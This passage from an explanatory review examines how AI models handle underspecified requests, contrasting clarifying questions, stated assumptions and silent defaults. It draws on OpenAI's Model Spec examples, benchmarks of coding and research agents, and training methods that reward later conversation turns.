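OpenAI doesn't explain why the model may guess about Rochester but not about the Giants. A mistake is about equally bad in both cases, since the user gets a list for the wrong city or the wrong team. The likely difference is in *p*, the share of users the default fits. Most people who ask about colleges in Rochester probably mean the one in New York, while people who ask about the Giants are divided among several teams. If a mistake is only twice as bad as a question, asking is better than a silent default when the default fits fewer than half of users, which is plausible for the Giants but much less so for Rochester. In either case the user would easily catch a wrong guess,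 because the reply names the city or team at the start.

The Valentine's card example seems to go against the advice to attempt the task first. OpenAI reasons that a completely generic card "would not really advance the conversation". That judgement is debatable, since someone with no idea what to write may find a draft easier to react to than three questions.

A wrong answer could do more harm in the pill example. The user wants to know what the pill is for, so they are unlikely to notice if the model misidentifies it, and they might take the wrong medicine. The model can ask for the name in one line. OpenAI also rejects a bare "I can't answer that" because it gives the user nothing to do next.

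The Node.js comment is a stated assumption that fits in a code-only answer. A programmer who reads the code will see it. But OpenAI notes elsewhere in the document that software often uses a model's output directly, in which case a person might never see the comment.

In all of these examples, the request is visibly missing information. The ibuprofen question, by contrast, looks complete, so a model could handle every example correctly and still fail to ask about blood thinners.

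In a closer example from the *Model Spec*, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. OpenAI prefers a gentle reply that avoids a flat "no", because the user may be a parent with a child listening. The model does not need to ask who is there, because one reply suits both audiences. For ibuprofen, however, the only advice safe for everyone is a referral.

### Assistants that act for the user

An assistant that books flights or deletes files can do damage before the user has read anything. OpenAI therefore wants the model to be more cautious about unclear instructions in these settings and to limit harm that can't be reversed.

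In one example, a user asks an assistant to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant lists its plans, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 budget, and asks for approval. Stating assumptions works much like asking a clarifying question here, because the assistant books nothing until the user replies. But the user still has to read the list, and someone who approves it without noticing the budget misses an assumption, as does someone who skips the first line of an answer about ibuprofen.

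Another user wants to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. Archiving makes a mistake easy to undo, which lowers *L*, so the assistant has less need to ask which emails matter.

OpenAI has also given ChatGPT users a way to correct a model's assumptions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), from March 2026 GPT-5.4 Thinking could show a plan at the start of its work, so that users could change its direction before it finished. This takes less effort than waiting for a complete answer and asking for another, but users who start a long piece of research and return only for the result miss the chance to object to the plan.

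Other changes that spring may have made models less likely to state their assumptions. OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant, a faster model, to produce fewer unnecessary caveats, and two weeks later it reduced teaser phrases such as "If you want…". A stated assumption is a kind of caveat, and "If you want, tell me your budget and I can narrow this down" is one of the four responses that the guideline permits. A model trained to drop padding could easily drop these useful sentences too.

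### From the 2024 draft to the 2026 revision

The first version of the *Model Spec*, from 2024, had a simpler default, which OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists as "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". Expressing uncertainty was a separate default. According to OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the company then meant the document to guide researchers and the people who label training data. By October 2025, the guideline put less emphasis on asking. Its title also covered assumptions, and the model was supposed to avoid trivial questions and usually attempt the task first.

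On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a way to help models use good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and found them similar overall. By his account, a model given an ambiguous question should now cover all the possibilities if it can, which amounts to a branching answer, and should seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. He criticises many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to help in difficult cases.

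Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection in the revision on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's view of what people intend and prefer. In Mowshowitz's summary of several pages of such instructions, the model should adapt to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of the request or revealing private information. Where possible, it should use the information silently or naturally.

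Memory can make a question unnecessary. If an earlier chat shows that the user takes apixaban, the model can warn against ibuprofen straight away. But if the model relies on a memory without mentioning it, it creates another silent default, and the memory may be out of date or not apply. A woman who was pregnant in the spring may have given birth by the autumn, and a man who takes apixaban may be asking on behalf of his daughter. A few words such as "since you take apixaban" would let him notice the mistake. Leaving a memory unmentioned does little harm when it concerns a baseball team, but the model should mention it when it concerns a medicine.

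OpenAI also moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but he also reports an assessment from Claude Opus, an AI model, that it did not change what users could do in practice.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. Outsiders can test a rule that comes with examples by typing in the question about Rochester and reading the reply. An approach based on character leaves more of the choice between asking and assuming to the model's judgement, which is harder to check. But it may do better on questions unlike any of the examples, such as the ibuprofen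 question.

### What the instructions assume about users

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the *Model Spec* usually aims zero to three months ahead of current model behaviour, and that production models do not yet fully match it. Even a model that followed the guideline perfectly would protect users only if OpenAI is right about how people behave. The next section covers tests of what models do.

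OpenAI tells the model to presume that people have goals and preferences similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being", partly to avoid needless questions. This works for tastes and intentions, but it works badly if a model extends it to medical facts, because a person can be typical in most respects and unusual in the one that matters. In the earlier example with four conditions, most users had at least one of them, although fewer than half had any given one.

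The guideline also treats users' time as valuable, and OpenAI has some evidence for this. According to its release notes, it shortened GPT-5.2's default thinking time in January 2026 because it saw that users preferred faster responses. But waiting for a reply is a different burden from answering a question, and someone who dislikes a twenty-second delay may be glad to give a one-word answer about blood thinners. OpenAI's preference for attempting the task first depends on how much of a burden it is to answer questions, and the guideline gives no figure for that.

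The guideline depends most on users correcting the model. It describes an assumption "that the user can correct", but this protects only users who do correct it. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A user who overlooks a false assumption is left with a hedged wrong answer at best, which OpenAI ranks below no answer.

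In its instructions for assistants that take actions, OpenAI warns that asking for approval of trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". Its guideline on assumptions has no similar warning, although the same thing could happen there. Someone who has read fifty accurate sentences beginning "I am assuming" may not read the next one carefully, even if it concerns something as important as blood thinners.

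## Automated tests: whether models notice missing facts and what they do

In most automated tests, researchers start with a complete question or task whose answer they know. They remove a fact, give a model both versions, and compare what it does. Because they chose which fact to remove, they know what is missing, which they could not learn from a conversation log. They can then count how often the model asks a question, states an assumption or simply answers, and measure how far its score falls.

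The way researchers remove information affects the result. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding assistants, leaves out the goal of a task, drops a constraint, or replaces a precise term with a vague one. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article for programmers, reports success rates of 89.02% with full details and 8.94% without them. The low rate mostly confirms that the rewriting worked, because the instructions for rewriting the tasks called for versions that nobody could code correctly without asking.

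The instructions given to the tested model also affect the results. The *ClarEval* prompt tells the assistant to ask about missing details instead of guessing. *LHAW* tells its agents that they have a tool for asking the user, and stresses precision to discourage arbitrary assumptions. A model that asks questions under such instructions may never ask any in an ordinary chat.

Removing facts also gives models a clue that something is missing, because the incomplete version contains less information. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) criticises a medical test for this, since a model could score well by relying on how much information it was given. That shortcut would fail on the ibuprofen question, where one "yes" is enough to settle the advice but three "no" answers are not.

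### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

A model that answers an unclear question directly may have failed to detect the ambiguity, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) separated these cases by giving models the same questions under different instructions. In one condition the model had to answer, and in another it had to judge whether the question was ambiguous.

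The test used 1,000 factual questions from a collection called AmbigQA, 575 of which people had already labelled as ambiguous. Su and Cardie give the example "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The test put these questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba, and another model classified their replies.

Most models correctly labelled about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but typically gave an answer more than 95% of the time when asked to respond. Claude models asked clarifying questions most often, but for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

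The recognition rates somewhat overstate how well most models detect ambiguity, because most models also called many clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would recognise 100% of the ambiguous ones. Some of the apparent knowledge is therefore a tendency to find ambiguity once the prompt mentions it. GPT-4 tended instead to call questions clear. It was right about roughly 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

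Su and Cardie repeated the test with relevant Wikipedia passages attached. Average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked even fewer clarifying questions and were no better at recognising ambiguity. Su and Cardie think the passages mainly made the questions look answerable. An assistant that searches the web before answering could have the same problem. For example, a search about ibuprofen and back pain returns a dose, which makes the question look settled.

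The 95% figure may overstate the share of silent defaults, because the classification has no category for stated assumptions or branching answers and counts both as ordinary answers. For example, a reply that begins "In the 1982 film" is counted this way even though it shows the reader which version the model assumed. A later section covers CondAmbigQA, a test of branching. Even the newest models in the study, such as GPT-4.1, are well behind current ones, so the exact rates are out of date. The questions are also ambiguous in their wording, and models may do worse when personal facts are missing, because those gaps are harder to detect.

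### Finding the one missing fact

To ask a useful question, a model also has to work out which fact would settle the answer. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that can be solved by learning a single missing value.

In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must find how many she has left. The number left, *y*, equals the starting number, *x*₀, minus the number eaten, *x*₁. The problem gives *x*₁ = 1 but not *x*₀. The model chooses among three options:

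- no question is needed;
- ask for *x*₀;
- ask for *x*₁.

Only *x*₀ is correct, because the model already has *x*₁. Random guessing would take two tries on average.

Other problems are longer. The logic problems give rules about a person called Alice, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and involve between 10 and 59 possible properties. In the planning problems, the model must find the shortest way to rearrange stacked blocks without knowing exactly how they are stacked at the start.

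OpenAI's o1-preview chose the right question for 91% of the arithmetic word problems, 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the planning problems. No model exceeded 50% on the logic or planning problems. A simple program that searched ten steps deep found the right question for 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems, so the models had enough information but failed to reason correctly from it.

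Li and colleagues then checked whether the models had failed because they couldn't solve the underlying problems. They restored the missing value and, for each model, kept only the problems it could solve in at least one complete version. GPT-4o solved all 1,150 logic problems by this standard, but it had picked the right question for only 27.4% of them. Lucky guesses inflate the number solved, because each answer is either true or false. Even so, solving a complete problem and finding the gap in an incomplete one seem to be partly separate skills. On the planning problems, models also rarely chose "not sure" when they had that option.

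These experiments ended in March 2025, and newer models reason much better. But *QuestBench* lists the possible questions, which makes it easier than a real conversation in that respect. A model given "Do you take a blood thinner?" as an option has much less to work out than one given only a user's question about back pain.

### What researchers leave out of their queries

Wen and colleagues built UNDERSPEC-DR to test research agents that write long reports, which, unlike arithmetic problems, have no single right answer. They based the test on information that real users had left out.

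Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, used an agent called DR Tulu for two weeks. They asked questions from their own work, checked each report, and rewrote the query until the result satisfied them. The agent could not hold a conversation, so every new attempt had to be a complete query. This produced 203 pairs of first and final queries, and in 176 of them the final query contained information missing from the first. Wen and colleagues sorted most of the additions into three kinds:

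- **Scope**, such as a period, place or population, was missing from 45% of the 176 first queries.
- **Terminology**, meaning a precise technical term or name, was missing from 37%.
- **Preferences**, such as criteria for a comparison or the format of the answer, were missing from 33%.

These kinds covered 94% of the 176 pairs, and 21% of the first queries lacked more than one.

Wen and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 mini remove the same kinds of information from queries in three existing benchmarks, and they checked the results by hand. To test whether the rewritten queries looked natural, they applied the same rewriting to the researchers' final queries and paired the results with the real first queries. GPT-4o correctly picked the machine-written query 58% of the time in one round and 54% in another, slightly better than guessing.

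DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 (with the same search tools as DR Tulu) answered both the complete and incomplete queries. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every report against what the complete query asked for. The table shows the results for queries with all three kinds of information removed, or as many of the three as the query originally contained. The last three columns show how often the agent asked the user a question instead of answering, stated an assumption, or gave no sign of noticing a gap.

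| Benchmark | Agent | Score, complete | Score, incomplete | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.294 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | 0.215 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi | 0.840 | 0.334 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.477 | 0.308 | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 0.524 | 0.377 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
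| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi | 0.438 | 0.207 | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.457 | 0.258 | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 | 0.391 | 0.214 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi | 0.431 | 0.259 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Scores fell by 28% to 65%. Removing only the scope or only the technical terms also usually lowered scores significantly, while removing preferences had less effect. In most runs the agents gave no sign of noticing that information was missing, although DR Tulu stated an assumption in about half of its runs on DeepResearch Bench.

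Removing details from the query had little effect on how well sources supported the reports. Wen and colleagues checked whether cited documents backed the claims attached to them for the two agents that give citations. With all the details removed, the share of citations that passed went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. About half of DR Tulu's citations failed even with a complete query, so "grounded" here means only that missing details did not make the citations significantly worse.

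A well-cited report can miss the point, and a reader who checks the citations might find nothing wrong. In one example, the complete query was about nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils removed. When the query didn't mention tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

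Other omissions did no harm. When Wen and colleagues removed "moderate-to-severe" from a query about how methotrexate treats eczema, DR Tulu's answer still covered those cases and kept its perfect score.

Missing details also changed how the agents searched. They switched topics more often, narrowed their searches less, and used more search terms that appeared neither in the query nor in anything they had found. The agents were probably filling the gaps with what they had learned in training. Wen and colleagues suggest that developers could watch for such terms as a sign that the user has left something out.

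### Whether stating an assumption made the reports worse

Agents that noticed a gap usually stated an assumption and carried on. Wen and colleagues compared these runs with runs in which the agent didn't notice the gap, under four conditions: scope removed, terminology obscured, preferences removed, and everything removed. In three conditions, the runs with a stated assumption lost more quality. The comparison can't show whether stating assumptions is a poor strategy, because the agents themselves decided when to state one.

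Suppose that stating an assumption has no effect on the score. Small gaps in 100 queries lower the score by 10 points each, and large gaps in another 100 lower it by 40. An agent notices 10 of the small gaps and 40 of the large ones, and states an assumption for each. The runs with a stated assumption then lose 34 points on average and the others lose 22, only because the agent notices large gaps more often. Wen and colleagues similarly suggest that the gaps agents failed to notice may have been mild enough for them to guess what the user meant. The eczema query fits this explanation.

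The comparison also pools different benchmarks, and DeepResearch Bench supplied a disproportionate share of the stated assumptions, but this doesn't seem to explain the result, at least where all the details were missing. If every run had lost the average percentage for its agent and benchmark, runs with a stated assumption would have lost about 49% and unaware runs about 53%. Differences between queries within each benchmark are therefore the more likely cause.

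A fair test would randomly assign half of the runs on each query to an agent told to state its assumptions, and the other half to the same agent told to answer without stating them. Even that would measure only the quality of the first report. The existing test was not designed to let anyone correct an assumption.

The test penalizes asking just as heavily, because nobody replied to the agents' questions and a run that ended in one had no report to score. If the table's averages include such runs, part of GPT-5.4's loss comes from asking, which may have been the right thing to do.

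What the results do show is that stating an assumption does not by itself make the first answer fit the user's needs.

### Coding agents that can ask

In software tasks, researchers can measure how much the answer to a question helps an agent by running the finished code. *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used benchmark. Its test, later named Ambig-SWE, has three versions of each task. The agent gets the full report, a summary without the important details, or the summary and a simulated user who has the full report. In the third version, the prompt required the agent to ask the user questions, because agents without that instruction almost never did.

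*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) used incomplete tasks from the same benchmark but let the agent decide when to ask. In one setup, a single agent did everything. In another, a second agent watched for signs of missing information while the main agent edited the code. The last three rows of the table show the study's success rates, as given in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*. The first two rows come from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, and the approximate figures there follow from the ratios they report.

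| Agent | Incomplete task, no questions | Incomplete task, with questions | Complete task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | about 15% | 26.8% | about 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | not given | 39.6% | about 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, single agent | 54.8% | 61.2% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, two agents | 54.8% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| Kimi K2.6, two agents | not given | 69.4% | 72.8% |

With two agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 regained nearly all the performance it had lost because of the missing details. It asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, about three each time. Kimi K2.6 asked questions on 87% of them, almost nine each time, and did no better overall.

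These results also contain a real case of the selection problem in the research-agent test. The two-agent version of Claude solved 66% of the tasks on which it asked questions and 77% of those on which it did not, because it asked about the harder tasks. The version that couldn't ask solved about 78% of the tasks that drew no questions, so it must have solved only about 44% of those that did. The two-agent version did more than 20 percentage points better on that harder group, so its lower success rate there doesn't show that asking does harm. The second agent seems to have added little apart from the questions, since the success rate hardly changed where it asked none.

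The single agent asked 44% of its questions late, after committing to an approach, while the two-agent version asked most of its questions early or midway. An agent that discovers a missing fact late has to redo work, and one that never discovers it builds every later step on its first guess. Huang and colleagues note that such a guess may become visible only in the final answer, if at all.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested whether agents could tell complete tasks from incomplete ones, by mixing the two and varying how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the incomplete tasks. With strong encouragement, it failed to ask on 18% of them and asked unnecessarily on 3% of the complete tasks. Llama 3.1 70B, under moderate encouragement, asked on nearly every task, including 95% of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked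 under any prompt. The effect of encouraging questions therefore depends on the model.

The models' questions also differed in quality. Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they could not find there, such as which method had failed. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that a user would not know. In a conversation about ibuprofen, this would be like asking for a kidney test result when most people know only whether a doctor has ever told them they have kidney disease.

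Agents are generally better at understanding what a user wants overall than at finding the missing details. *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) found that agents that build websites understood the broad request but rarely identified or resolved missing requirements. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared the work of three coding agents with a list of points they should have clarified before coding. All three covered the purpose and scope of a task best. Codex covered only about 42% of the points on how the code should be organised and what the data meant.

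The comparison of expected losses showed that an agent should be more willing to ask when a mistake could do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested this with 69 families of tasks in running and maintaining computer systems. The instructions varied in how clearly they identified the target and in how much damage a mistake could do, while the safe action stayed the same. Unclear targets were the main reason that agents changed the wrong thing, but signs of greater potential damage only weakly affected their behaviour. The agents apparently gave too little weight to *L*, the loss from a mistake.

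### Assumptions inside generated code

A model that writes code without asking questions still has to decide whatever the request left open. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, tried to make those decisions visible. Wu defines an implicit assumption as one that is absent from the request, affects how the code behaves, and has at least one alternative that would also satisfy the request but produce meaningfully different code.

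One request is for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token. Typical generated code for it contains at least five assumptions:

- It protects passwords with MD5, a method too weak for that purpose.
- It issues session tokens that never expire.
- After three failed attempts it stops with a bare error message.
- It keeps sessions in memory, so they disappear when the program restarts.
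- It searches through the records one by one, which is slow with many users.

Code that uses MD5 to protect passwords may pass every test of whether people can log in. A programmer who knows about password security would object at once, but someone who doesn't would have no reason to check, like a user who has never heard that ulcers matter when taking ibuprofen.

Wu's benchmark has 180 programming tasks with 676 assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task in programs of about 11 lines. The tool gives a model the request and the code, has it list every assumption, meaning a decision that the request did not require, and links each one to the lines it affects. A programmer can then change an assumption, and the tool rewrites only the lines linked to it.

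Wu scored the lists with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of reference assumptions a model found with the share of its own entries that matched the reference. The best combination of open models reached 0.816 when an entry only had to name the right kind of decision, such as one about error handling. The score fell to 0.66 when the description also had to identify the same decision. The difference matters because a user can't correct "an assumption about security" without knowing which one.

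GPT-4o wrote the reference list, and two developers verified only the part covering 30 of the tasks, which left 109 assumptions. GPT-4o also scored highest, at 0.884, probably in part because it was compared with its own work. Only five of the 676 assumptions concern security, where a mistake could do the most damage, and the individual models scored only about 0.5 on those.

Comments in the code revealed only about 18% of the reference assumptions, even under the looser matching. In a preliminary trial on 30 tasks, Wu had a model write the questions it would ask before coding. These questions matched the assumptions in the code less well than a list written afterwards, with an F1 of 0.37 against 0.59. A model may ask about things that turn out not to matter, then make decisions it never asked about. For code, which is usually easy to change before anyone runs it, this favours listing the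 assumptions afterwards rather than asking first.

But nearly four assumptions for every eleven lines of code is a lot to read. Many are trivial, such as whether a function returns an empty list or an error when it finds nothing. Wu's tool rates each assumption's severity as low, medium or high, which might help programmers find the password problem among the others. Wu's experiments measured how well the tool finds, locates and revises assumptions, but did not test whether programmers read the list.

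### Simulated users and chosen gaps

The gains from asking depend heavily on who answers. The simulated user in Ambig-SWE had the full report, the developers' discussion of it, and the names of the files that needed changing. It answered questions this material covered and otherwise said it did not have the information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that it may be more cooperative than real users. In ClarEval, a program selects a reply by matching the agent's question against preset keywords.

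A simulated user of this kind never gets annoyed, closes the window, or denies taking a blood thinner because they don't recognise its name. The tests can therefore measure how much a correct answer from the user helps the model, but not the burden of a question on the user, *c*, or the share of people who can answer it correctly. A later section compares simulated users with real ones in health conversations.

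Models score lower when the simulated user is harder to work with. In SWE-INTERACT, a test from Scale Labs, the user starts with vague instructions, reveals requirements gradually, reviews the agent's work and asks for changes. The best models solved about 50% of comparable tasks when they got everything in one message, but 25% in SWE-INTERACT. Some of that drop comes from new demands and revisions, so it doesn't measure the effect of missing facts alone.

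Another limitation is that researchers can remove only facts that someone wrote down, so most of these tests cover facts that a person thought worth mentioning. They miss cases such as a pregnant woman who never thinks to mention her pregnancy. The logs that Wen and colleagues collected come closer, because the users really had omitted the information. But the users rewrote a query only when the report disappointed them. If a report rested on a wrong assumption and still looked right, they had no reason to try again, and the omission never entered the data.

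## Training experiments: why models answer at once and how that changes

Many of the models in the previous section could recognise an ambiguous question when told to look for one, but they rarely asked about it. Several research groups trace this to a stage of training in which raters compare replies.

### Why a question earns no reward

The explanation has four steps:

1. A rater sees a user's message, such as the question about ibuprofen, and two or more possible replies. One reply gives a dose, and another asks about blood thinners and ulcers.
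2. The rater picks the better reply without seeing how the conversation would continue. The dose looks like a complete answer, while the question gives the user nothing yet.
3. The benefit of asking appears a turn later, when the user mentions an old ulcer and gets different advice. The rater never sees that turn, so the question earns no credit for it.
4. Training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of reply that raters picked. After many such comparisons, it answers at once.

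Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) proposed this explanation as a conjecture in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. They added that raters often cannot tell what the user wanted. A rater who assumes, as the model does, that the user is a healthy adult will see nothing wrong with the dose.

They also used a language model to classify 600 real requests to chatbots, and found that more than 23% lacked an important fact. GPT-4 usually answered even these directly. To test how well this habit served users, they simulated people who wanted a film that met up to four requirements but mentioned only some of them. The score was the share of requirements that the recommended films met. A clarifying question ranked last at the first step, with a score of zero, because it recommended nothing. After the user replied, the recommendations scored much higher than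 direct answers, especially when the original request had mentioned at most one requirement.

Branching answers scored lower than direct ones in this test, partly because the score averaged over every film in the reply, including films for branches that did not apply to the user.

### How well the evidence supports this

The film test shows that judging only the first reply undervalues questions, but it does not show that raters' choices made GPT-4 answer directly. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) comes closer to showing this because it examines training data. In UltraFeedback, a widely used set of compared replies, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. However, the count includes questions of any kind, and UltraFeedback is synthetic, so the difference may not reflect what people prefer.

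The same study trained a small model, Mistral 7B, and compared its messages with what people had written at the same points in emotional support conversations. The longer the model trained on preferences, the less its clarifying questions coincided with people's (a correlation of −0.78). Models trained on real human feedback also used fewer questions and acknowledgements overall than they had before.

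Preference training cannot be the whole explanation, though. Clarifying questions made up about 3% of the human messages but only 0.47% of Mistral's before preference training. Mistral's rate afterwards was 0.93%, but its two rates are too low to compare reliably. Mistral may have learned part of its habit of answering without asking from the example conversations it was trained to imitate earlier, in which the assistant asked few questions.

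*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives one example of how an automatic judge can reward answering at once. A user asked for code to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. Another asked about the user's preferences first. A language model rated the first reply more helpful, although its code was wrong. When the researchers scored the replies by simulating the next two or three turns, the question scored clearly higher.

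None of these studies had human raters judge the same replies twice, once alone and once after seeing the next turn. That would be the most direct test of the explanation.

### Rewards that count later turns

If raters stop too early, one remedy is to let the conversation continue before scoring the first reply. In an invented example, 100 simulated users ask about ibuprofen, and the default answer fits 80 of them. The reward in this example is 1 for correct final advice and 0 for wrong advice, minus 0.05 for each extra message the user has to write.

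| First reply | Users with correct advice at the end | Average penalty for extra messages | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent default | 80% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Clarifying question | 100% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Stated assumption, corrected by every user it does not fit | 100% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Stated assumption, corrected by half of them | 90% | 0.005 | 0.895 |

This reward scores the silent default lowest of the four, although a rater who saw only the first message might well prefer it. Whether the model learns to ask or to state an assumption depends on how the simulated users behave, because stating an assumption earns more than asking only if at least 79% of affected users correct it. The reward also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the default fitted 97% of users, the silent default would earn 0.97 and training would discourage asking, even if the other 3% risked a stomach bleed.

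In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) used a reward of this kind for factual questions with several possible answers. A model wrote six clarifying questions for each factual question. Simulated users who wanted different answers replied to each clarifying question, and a model then gave each user a final answer. The best clarifying question was the one that led the most users to the answer they wanted. The researchers trained the model to prefer such questions and compared it with a version trained on the same candidates, but scored by a reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies.

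With Llama 3 as the base model, training on simulated outcomes gave an F1 score of 36.5 out of 100, against 30.9 for training on single-reply scores and 24.8 for answering directly. Across all three base models, training on simulated outcomes beat training on single-reply scores by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Only the scoring differed between these two methods, so this is good evidence that scoring each reply in isolation is a poor way to find useful questions. It does not show that single-reply scoring favours answers over questions, because all the candidates in this comparison were questions.

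The advantage of asking over answering directly is probably overstated. Asking also raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9 on questions with only one right answer, where there was nothing to clarify. The simulated user knew the expected answer, and its replies probably contained hints, even though the researchers removed replies that stated the answer outright. A real user who doesn't know the answer couldn't give such hints.

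CollabLLM applies the idea to longer tasks. Its reward for a reply is the average score of several simulated continuations. Each score is the sum of task success and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for the conversation's length. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the model before this training, both with and without instructions to ask questions. On difficult maths problems, the trained model was right 16.5% of the time, against 12.5% with instructions and 11.0% without. In coding, 13.0% of its programs passed their tests, against 11.0% and 9.3% respectively. Simulating two turns ahead gave most of the benefit without too much computation.

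They also had 201 people each use one of the three versions to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people spent 10.4% less time. This suggests that its questions were worth the effort of answering, at least for writing. But everyone had to stay for at least eight turns, so the study could not measure how many people would have left when the assistant answered with a question.

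### Hidden details and unformed preferences

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* describes a simpler reward. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of the removed details that its description included.

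The untrained Qwen3-8B recovered 27.7% of the hidden details when it was allowed one question per detail, and the trained version recovered 78.2%. Without questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so training improved the model's questions but not its guesses.

The trained assistant also did better with people. In a preregistered study, 76 participants tried to recreate a photograph by describing it and answering the assistant's questions for as long as they wished. The final image's similarity to the photograph rose about twice as much with the trained assistant as with the untrained one. Participants using the trained assistant also answered fewer questions, 2.81 per round instead of 4.90, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534.

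The burden fell only in some respects. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, people's answers were about 17 words longer, and the whole exchange contained more text. Participants may have stopped earlier because they were satisfied or because long questions are tiring. They could also look up every answer in the photograph in front of them, whereas other users may not know the answer to a question such as whether their tablets thin the blood.

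Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, deal with users who cannot answer because they have not yet decided what they want. Their simulated user has a tree of preferences that runs from vague to specific, for example from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat". At first the user is aware of only the vague ones. The user cannot answer "What type of pet?", but can recognise the preference for a cat when a draft or question mentions one. The model earns one point for each newly discovered preference, minus a penalty for long replies.

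In creative writing, the trained Qwen3-8B reached a discovery score of 45.2%, compared with 39.0% for the untrained model with suitable instructions and 35.2% without them. In technical writing, the trained Llama model did no better than the untrained one. Instructions alone made Llama worse in all three types of task, because the simulated users could not answer most of its questions. CollabLLM did poorly for the same reason.

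The study with 75 people gives only weak support. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84% rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the model with instructions. If the three groups were equal in size, those figures represent 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained and untrained models differ by only one person.

Offering examples could also help with medical facts. People who do not recognise the term "blood thinner" may recognise "apixaban" or "warfarin" in a list.

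### Needless questions

A model told to ask more questions tends to ask them at the wrong times. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, an instruction to ask questions when necessary raised GPT-3.5's rate of follow-up questions from 11% to 42%, above the human rate of 28%. Its clarifying questions coincided with people's slightly less often than chance would predict. In the CollabLLM study, one person who used a model with such instructions complained that it kept asking the same questions.

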